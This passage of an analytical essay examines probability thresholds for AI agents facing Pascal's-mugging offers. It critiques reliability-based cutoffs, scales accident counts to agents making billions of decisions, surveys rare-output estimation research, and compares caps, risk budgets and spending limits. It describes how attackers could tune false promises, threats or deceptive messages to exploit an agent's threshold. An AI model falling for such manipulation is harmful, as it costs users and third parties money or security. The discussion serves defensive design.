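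Under this defence, the threshold varies from question to question, so there is no single number. Somebody still has to decide how poor the evidence must be before rounding down to zero is allowed, and Rethink Priorities concedes that this moves some of the arbitrariness elsewhere. A footnote in the essay raises another problem. If people always give some credence to a theory on which an event is impossible, zero is always within their range of probabilities, and they are always allowed to round down.

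### Razdan's threshold for a machine

Razdan, in *Bounding the Long Tail* (2026), offers a way to calculate a threshold for artificial agents that might meet a mugger. The mugger could get an agent that maximizes expected value to do something harmful, such as disclosing a password, by promising a large enough reward. He could promise any amount, because he would never have to keep the promise.

To stop this, Razdan takes over Nicholas Smith's rule, under which ε can vary between decisions, and derives ε in three steps:

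1. Estimate the probability that the agent's own faculties have failed, through a hardware fault, corrupted software, false perceptions or deception. Razdan suggests 10^-10 or less as an illustration for a well-designed system.
2. Disregard any hypothesis less probable than this, on the grounds that a failure would be a better explanation of any evidence for it.
3. Set ε at this probability or higher.

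Razdan compares the limit to the resolution of a microscope and the horizon of a black hole, because no evidence can restore a hypothesis once its probability has fallen below the limit.

With ε at 10^-10, the agent ignores Bostrom's mugger, whose probability of 10^-16 is a million times smaller. But ε depends on how long the decision takes, and Razdan gives no duration. Engineers often state reliability as the average time between failures, and a machine that fails once in a million hours has a one-in-a-million chance of failing in a given hour but only about 3 × 10^-10 in a given second. Under this method, less reliable agents also ignore larger risks. An agent that breaks down in one decision in a thousand would ignore every risk below one in a thousand, and current AI systems make mistakes far more often than once in ten billion decisions.

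A risk can matter even if it is less likely than a malfunction in the agent assessing it. Suppose an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of malfunctioning and can remove, for free, a one-in-100-million risk of a disaster that would kill a billion people. If the agent is working, the precaution saves ten lives in expectation. Allowing for the chance of a malfunction reduces this to 9.99999. Razdan argues that an agent that takes such a remote risk seriously must take its own malfunction even more seriously, which undermines its confidence in any decision. But a malfunctioning agent will decide badly whichever risks it considers, so the agent may as well choose what is best if it is working.

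### Can evidence rescue an improbable hypothesis?

The claim about the black hole is one that Bayes' rule can test. For a hypothesis H, a failure F and some data D,

P(H|D) / P(F|D) = [P(H) / P(F)] × [P(D|H) / P(D|F)]

A hypothesis that starts out less probable than a failure can therefore overtake it by predicting the data better. Suppose a new theory has a probability of 10^-12 and predicts exactly which string of 60 zeros and ones an instrument will record, and the agent then sees that string. If the agent's faculties have failed, or if nothing has failed and the string is random, the agent was equally likely to see any of the 2^60 possible strings.

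| Explanation | Probability before | Probability of this string | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| New theory | 10^-12 | 1 | 0.999999 |
| Random string, agent working | Almost 1 | 9 × 10^-19 | 9 × 10^-7 |
| Failed faculties | 10^-10 | 9 × 10^-19 | 9 × 10^-17 |

The theory started a hundred times less probable than a failure and ended about 10^16 times more probable. Seven correct bits would have made it more probable than a failure, and forty would have made it more likely than not.

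Agents need to make inferences like this all the time. Before an agent reads an eleven-digit telephone number, the probability of any particular number is about 10^-11, which is below Razdan's limit. If no evidence could raise the probability of a hypothesis that starts below the limit, the agent could never learn anyone's number.

Razdan takes the phrase "dead hypothesis" from the physicist E. T. Jaynes. But Jaynes's chapter *Elementary Hypothesis Testing* includes an example in which such a hypothesis becomes probable. A robot tests parts from a box and assumes that either a third or a sixth of them are defective. It also allows one chance in a million that the machine that made them has gone badly wrong and 99% are defective. After eleven defective parts in a row, the probability of this last hypothesis rises to about 63%.

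Razdan's claim is right about failures that predict the data just as well as the hypothesis does. Deception is the best example, because an attacker who controls the instrument can make it show whatever string he has announced. If the agent gives such deception a probability of 10^-11, it stays ten times more probable than the new theory however long the string is.

Jaynes explains this in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section on an experiment in which a woman guessed 9,410 of 37,100 cards correctly. That is nearly 26 standard deviations above the roughly 7,420 expected by chance. Jaynes put the probability of telepathy at 10^-10, the same figure as in Razdan's illustration, and the experiment didn't persuade him. Careless records, selective reporting, a hidden mirror or fraud would explain the score just as well, and he thought each was more likely than telepathy. A higher score would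 only have made him more confident that something was wrong with the experiment.

But people can also collect evidence against deception. Educated people in the eighteenth century dismissed stories of stones falling from the sky, until a fall at L'Aigle in 1803 left fragments that French scientists could study. When Jaynes and a colleague announced a huge improvement in a method of analysing signals, other researchers did not believe them. The two gave away their computer programs so that doubters could try the method on their own data, and it won acceptance. An agent could similarly check a surprising reading with another instrument.

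### Committees

Razdan also argues that a group of agents can safely consider smaller probabilities than one agent can, because a majority is much less likely to fail than any single member. If three agents fail independently, each with a probability of 10^-10, the probability that at least two fail is about

3 × (10^-10)² = 3 × 10^-20

The low probability of a majority failure depends almost entirely on the members failing independently. If there is one chance in a trillion that all three fail together, perhaps because they run the same faulty software or receive the same false data, the probability of a majority failure is at least 10^-12, and adding more members can't lower it below that. A deceptive message that causes one copy of a program to fail is likely to cause other copies that read it to fail too, so a committee of copies may be hardly more reliable than one.

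The result is worse if the members really are independent. A committee that lowers ε to 3 × 10^-20 has to count the 10^-16 chance that Bostrom's mugger will deliver, so under the expected value rule it hands over the wallet, although each member would have refused alone. Razdan could reply that the failure probability is only a lower limit on ε and that the committee may keep a higher value, but then something other than reliability has to determine that value.

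### Razdan's design norms

Razdan recommends that designers make an agent discard outcomes with a probability below ε before it compares its options. Razdan also recommends that the agent keep an estimate of how often offers are malicious, update it with experience, and adjust ε where deception is common. Razdan prefers that the agent's utility function have an upper limit but treats this as optional.

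Screening is open to the objection that Martin Smith illustrated with asbestos. Rethink Priorities gives the example of dividing a drive into inches. If a five-kilometre drive carries a one-in-100,000 chance of an accident, the chance per inch is about 5 × 10^-11. An agent that screens out probabilities below 10^-10 would ignore the risk of the whole drive unless it added up the probabilities first.

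Razdan doesn't want to rely on the upper limit, because an agent could reasonably have goals without a natural limit and because choosing a utility function to suit the decision rule seems ad hoc. The estimate of malicious offers is the most useful of the three recommendations because it uses evidence that an agent can collect and helps against ordinary fraud, where the probabilities are far above any proposed ε. It also shows that Razdan's threshold depends on more than the agent's own reliability.

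Razdan gives two replies to the objection that an agent might ignore a grave risk such as a nuclear meltdown: most catastrophic risks are far more probable than a cognitive failure, and specialists can analyse the rest with different thresholds. The first reply holds only if the agent is very reliable. The second implies that some probabilities below ε deserve attention, which the argument from cognitive failure was supposed to rule out. Razdan proposes testing different values of ε in simulations with deceptive actors, but reports no results.

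Another danger, according to Jaynes, is that a robot could turn sceptical, in a way its makers could not control, just when they were telling it something startling and true. An agent that assigns a probability of 10^-11 to some new kind of accident should raise that probability when reliable reports of one arrive. It can do so if it updates its probabilities before comparing them with the threshold ε, but not if it ignores evidence for anything whose initial probability is below ε.

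## Choosing a value for an artificial agent

A probability that looks tiny for one decision can be large for a program that runs on millions of computers at once. Suppose a company deploys an agent that makes a billion decisions a day. In a year it makes

10^9 × 365 = 3.65 × 10^11 decisions

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a figure of over 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that rate, something it does once in a million messages happens more than 2,500 times a day.

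### A billion decisions a day

Suppose an agent makes 3.65 × 10^11 decisions a year, and each carries one possible accident with a probability just below the agent's threshold. The agent ignores all of these possible accidents, and the expected number of accidents a year is about the threshold multiplied by the number of decisions.

| Threshold, applied to each decision | Accidents to expect in a year |
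|---|---|
| Buffon, 1 in 10,000 | 36.5 million |
| Borel, human scale, 1 in 1 million | 365,000 |
| Aviation, one type of failure, 1 in 1 billion | 365 |
| Razdan's illustration, 1 in 10 billion | 37 |
| Monton, 1 in 2 quadrillion | 0.0002 |

Buffon and Borel chose their thresholds for one day of a person's life, and aviation regulators set theirs for one hour of flight. A threshold for a risk that people take once a day is unsuitable for a program that takes the risk a billion times a day.

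Counting opportunities gives the designer a better answer. To keep the chance of even one ignored accident in the year below 1%, the union bound requires

ε ≤ 0.01 / (3.65 × 10^11) ≈ 3 × 10^-14

The designer chooses both the 1% risk and the one-year period, and 1% is far too high for a disaster that kills a million people. The number of possible accidents per decision is also uncertain. If it is a hundred instead of one, the threshold has to be a hundred times smaller, which makes even Monton's number too large.

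Setting an artificial agent's threshold by its reliability works badly. Under that rule, an agent that errs in one decision in a thousand could ignore 365 million accidents a year, on top of its own errors. The designer also can't make the accidents rare enough, as a cryptographer can by lengthening a key.

### What a flawless test can show

To use a threshold of 10^-14, the designer needs some way to tell which accidents are that rare. The most direct way is to run trials and apply Mantel and Bryan's calculation for their hundred mice. With 95% confidence instead of their 99%, the highest probability p that fits n independent trials without an accident is given by

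(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without an accident, statisticians can be 95% confident that the probability of an accident in each trial is at most about 3/n, a result they call the rule of three.

Supporting a probability as low as 10^-14 in this way would take 3 × 10^14 trials without an accident, or more than 800 years at a billion trials a day. One year without an accident supports a probability of only about 8 × 10^-12, which is 300 times higher than the 1% target allows.

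Waiting longer gives only limited assurance. A flawless record over n decisions is still consistent with an average of three accidents in the next n, and so with a 95% chance of at least one. To limit the chance of an accident in the coming year to 1%, the flawless record has to cover 300 years.

A test that is too short also doesn't show how much longer it needs to be. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that if an event's probability is far below 1/n, n samples will almost always contain no instance of it, whether the probability is 10^-10 or 10^-20.

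### How well language models judge small probabilities

The agent could instead estimate the probabilities itself, as Pascal does with the mugger. Researchers have tested how well language models estimate probabilities, but mostly ordinary ones. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), models estimated how often AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks, with calibration errors of 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. Those errors are small for success rates, but even 1.6 percentage points is more than 500 billion times the threshold of 3 × 10^-14.

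*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on invented memos for which the exact probabilities are known. One memo describes a company with a 12.3% chance of defaulting on its debts. The scoring rule suits such cases but barely penalizes errors about tiny probabilities. The penalty for answering one in a million when the truth is 10^-14 is less than a hundredth of the penalty for answering 11.7% for the company. A model could therefore score almost perfectly while overstating tiny probabilities by a factor of a hundred million.

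Forecasts of real events have the same limitation. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) covers 1,367 events and finds that a strong model was almost always right when it gave a probability below 10% or above 90%. But a range of 0 to 10% puts 5% and 10^-14 in the same group. Even if a model had called all 1,367 events practically impossible and none had happened, the rule of three would support only the claim that the probability of such events is below about one in 456.

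*OpenEstimate* (2025) finds that six leading models' estimates of quantities in health care, finance and other fields were about as informative as five samples of real data. Five samples can help estimate an average, but if none of them includes an accident, the probability of an accident could still be as high as 45% (at 95% confidence).

More capable models may not solve this. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill and Lee, 2026) examines forecasts of processes that accelerate and may suddenly change course, such as epidemics and hyperinflation. More capable models gave worse forecasts of the full range of outcomes. They looked better when Merrill and Lee scored the same forecasts against a single cutoff, so a developer who used only that score would have missed the problem.

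An agent may also misinterpret verbal expressions of probability. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that models assign higher numbers to these expressions than people do, and that larger models are not reliably better. An agent that reads a human expert's "very unlikely" may therefore take into account a possibility that the expert meant it to ignore. Some older models had trouble even distinguishing the unlikely from the impossible. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) found conditions in which every model they tested did worse than chance, for example by rating an impossible event (a parking ticket from a brake) as more probable than an unlikely one (a parking ticket from an explorer). However, they measured the probability that the models assigned to each sentence, and a model that reasons before answering may do better.

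None of these tests could show that a model is right about a probability of 10^-14, even if it is.

### Measuring what a model rarely does

Researchers have made more progress on the narrower question of how often a model will do a particular thing. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to several models. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it always chose the most likely next word. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

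Drawing so many answers takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model to make harmful answers common, then corrected for this by giving less weight to answers the change had made more likely. Suppose the altered model answers harmfully half the time, and each harmful answer is 5,000 times as likely as it was in the original. The original's probability of a harmful answer is then 1/2 × 1/5,000, or one in 10,000. They estimated probabilities of about that size this way from 500 samples, 10 to 20 times fewer than direct sampling needs. They also found that innocent rewording of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a measurement for one wording may not hold for another.

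Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated much lower probabilities. They adjusted the model's weights to make the event common, and tested more than 300 events with probabilities as low as 10^-9 on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For one type of event with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-7, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling. On the smaller model, 95% of the estimates for events below 10^-7 typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

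Liu and colleagues leave the model unchanged. They pause it at intervals and continue more copies of the partial answers that seem to be heading towards the event. They give these copies smaller weights so that the final estimate is right on average.

These methods can also give wrong estimates with no sign of error. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared several of them on very small models, for probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. Some often returned zero for the rarest events, and another tended to overestimate their probabilities. An agent that relied on an estimate of zero would ignore the event at any threshold.

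A designer can also extrapolate from a small test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each test question was to produce a dangerous answer, then used the few highest probabilities to predict the highest in a much larger set. When they extrapolated from 900 questions to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Their method works for sets up to 1,000 times larger than the test, so a designer would still have to test 365 million decisions to make a forecast for 3.65 × 10^11.

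Dorman and Gillman (2026) warn in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that events almost impossible to observe in testing will occur in public use. The rarest events that Yang and colleagues checked have probabilities more than 30,000 times the threshold for the billion-decision agent. All these methods need a specified behaviour, so they can't estimate the chance that a stranger will keep a promise.

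### Offers made to pass the threshold

Accidents happen at the same rate whatever threshold the designer picks, but people who make offers can adapt to it. Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, notes that Bostrom's mugger asks Pascal for his probability separately from promising a payoff. An agent that truthfully reports its credences helps an attacker in the same way. The danger is greatest for agents that follow the expected value rule, and some language models come fairly close to following it. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared the risky choices of 20 models with those of an expected-payoff maximizer and found that reasoning models tended towards rational choice.

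How much an attacker can get depends on how fast the agent's belief falls as the promise grows. Suppose the agent assigns probability 0.1/√V to a stranger keeping a promise worth V dollars. Larger promises are then less believable, but their expected value still rises. If the agent ignores probabilities below ε, the largest promise it will consider is (0.1/ε)² dollars, and the most it will pay for that promise is 0.01/ε dollars.

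| Threshold | Largest promise considered | Most the agent will pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 million | $100 |
| 1 in 1 million | $10 billion | $10,000 |
| 1 in 10 billion | $10^18 | $100 million |
| 3 × 10^-14 | $10^25 | $330 billion |

The threshold that protects the public from rare accidents therefore also exposes the agent most to false promises. The threshold does not itself limit the size of a promise, and the limits in the table exist only because the agent's belief eventually falls below ε. If an attacker finds a story that keeps the agent's credence at one in a million however large the reward, an agent with any lower threshold will pay up to $1 million for a promise of $10^12, and up to $10^24 for a promise of $10^30. If belief instead fell as fast as the promise grew, say as 0.1/V for a promise of $V, no promise would be worth more than ten cents, and the agent would not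 need a threshold to refuse to pay more.

An agent's threshold can also determine whether it gives in to an improbable threat. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and meets someone who threatens to destroy paperclips on a cosmic scale. A credence of 10^-12 in the threat could make the AI give in. It would ignore the threat if it used Razdan's threshold of 10^-10, but not if it used a threshold of 3 × 10^-14.

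An attacker can also repeat a modest offer. An agent with Buffon's threshold would pay $99 for a promise of $1 million, so an attacker who made 10,000 such offers a day would collect $990,000. Copies of the agent that share records would learn from the broken promises. But if they relied on counting alone, then by the rule of three they would need 30,000 broken promises, costing about $3 million, to put the chance of payment below one in 10,000. With a threshold of one in a million and offers priced at $9,900, they would need three million broken promises, costing about $30 billion. The attacker may also change the story so that old records seem not to apply, so an agent that keeps track of malicious offers, as Razdan advises, should group them broadly.

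A high threshold is also dangerous because it can lead an agent to accept losing bets. A commenter on *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* describes an "Inverse Lottery" with 10,000 tickets, in which every holder gets $1 except one, who must pay $20,000. Each ticket loses about a dollar on average, but an agent that ignores chances of one in 10,000 would treat it as a free dollar. If the agent took a billion tickets a day, it would lose about $1 billion a day. With a threshold of 3 × 10^-14, an attacker offering the same $1 prize would have to attach a debt of more than $33 trillion to the losing ticket, and nobody could collect it.

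Kaczmarek would screen offers by how outlandish they are. He compares a stranger who promises to save a quadrillion people by magic with a warlord who will release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn a week from now. Even if the two chances are equally small, he would refuse the stranger and consider the warlord's offer, because snow, unlike magic, fits our best understanding of the world. This would rule out the most outlandish offers. But he grants that the warlord may be lying, and the screen would miss most fraud because most fraud doesn't involve claims of magic.

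### Comparing the designs

The table compares five designs, using the billion-decision agent and the same assumption about how it believes promises. The budget covers the possibilities that the agent ignores in a year, and the cap limits how good or bad any outcome can count as.

| Design | Accidents ignored in a year | Most it will pay for a promise |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed value, 1 in 10,000 | Up to 36.5 million | $100 |
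| Fixed value, 3 × 10^-14 | Under 1% chance of any | $330 billion |
| Budget shared over all decisions | Depends on the budget | No limit if the promise has none |
| 3 × 10^-14 for harms, 1 in 1 million for gains | Under 1% chance of any | $10,000 |
| 3 × 10^-14 with a $10 million cap | Under 1% chance of any | About $320 |

A single fixed value is easy to build and check, but no value does well in both columns.

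A single limit on ignored risk has to cover all copies of the agent combined. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* raises the question of whether to count the decisions of one person or of the whole species, and the same question applies to copies of a program. If a million copies each have a 1% chance per year of an accident from the risks they ignore, the company should expect 10,000 such accidents a year.

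The company can set different thresholds for different decisions within the same budget. Suppose it accepts an expected loss of $1 million a year from everything its agent ignores. It assigns half to the routine decisions, which have at most $1 at stake, and half to a million decisions with up to $1 billion at stake. The threshold is then about one in 730,000 for a routine decision and one in 2 billion for a large one. This is a sensible way to save effort, but the amount a stranger promises may have no upper limit, so no threshold above zero would keep the expected loss from ignoring such promises within the budget.

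Adding up the effects of all the copies also includes gains that each copy would ignore, as in Kosonen's example of the asteroid defence systems. Suppose a one-cent health check has one chance in 100 million of saving a life. Running it with every decision would cost $3.65 billion a year and save about 3,650 lives, at $1 million each. If a life is worth $10 million, the check is well worth its cost, yet a copy that ignored chances below one in a million would never run it.

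Separate thresholds for harms and gains make sense when missing a danger is worse than missing an opportunity. Similarly, Parulekar and Liu found that an estimator that tended to overestimate beat a more accurate one when they penalized underestimates much more heavily than overestimates. But an attacker can turn a promise into a threat to make the agent apply its lower threshold. The designer also has to decide whether a death that the health check would have prevented counts as a harm or a missed gain.

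The cap is the agent's main protection against promises. One commenter on *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* observes that limiting utility in effect limits what a mugger can offer. With a cap of $10 million, a promise with a credence of one in 10 billion is worth at most a tenth of a cent. Under the assumed pattern of belief, the attacker does best by promising exactly $10 million, and the agent will pay about $320. The designer can then keep the cutoff low enough that the agent still considers rare accidents. If each decision involves one possibility below the cutoff, ignoring them all costs at most 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 a year across all the copies.

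The cap makes the agent ignore the scale of a disaster. If a life counts as $10 million, an accident that kills a thousand people is no worse to this agent than one that kills a single person. A cap high enough to count all eight billion people would be $8 × 10^16, but the agent could then value a promise with a credence of one in 10 billion at up to $8 million. A smooth curve instead of a sharp limit would keep larger disasters slightly worse than smaller ones, but the designer would still have to choose where the curve flattens.

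Capping only the promised gains avoids this problem but leaves the agent open to threats. A spending limit would help with both. If the agent may not give a stranger more than $100 without a person's approval, nobody can take more than that with one story, whatever probability the agent assigns to it. For most commercial agents, this limit is probably a better safeguard than any value of ε. It does less for an agent whose most dangerous acts involve no payment, such as disclosing a password. Those acts would need their own approval rules.

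### Whose threshold should it be?

Users will differ in which probabilities they would ignore. *Thresholds for Pascal's mugging*, a blog post that asks readers for their own thresholds, notes that people have discussed principled thresholds comparatively little. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* argues that risks of one in a million or more should not count as muggings, because people routinely insure against or try to prevent them. Monton's threshold is 2 billion times smaller than one in a million.

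When only the user bears the risk, the user should choose the threshold. One user may accept a one-in-a-million chance of losing a draft to avoid confirming every change, while another may prefer to confirm.

Users shouldn't choose how much risk the agent imposes on other people. A careless or malicious user could raise the threshold until the agent ignored a danger to the user's neighbours. Even careful users can't see the total risk from all copies of the agent.

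The developer can see the total risk from the agent's decisions, but it also saves money when the agent checks less. A public authority should therefore limit the total risk to other people, much as aviation regulators set a limit for all system failures combined and then divide it among them. The developer can divide the authority's limit among the agent's decisions and show how it did so. Users could still make their own copies more careful than the authority requires, or let them make bets that are unlikely to pay off with the user's own money, up to a fixed sum.
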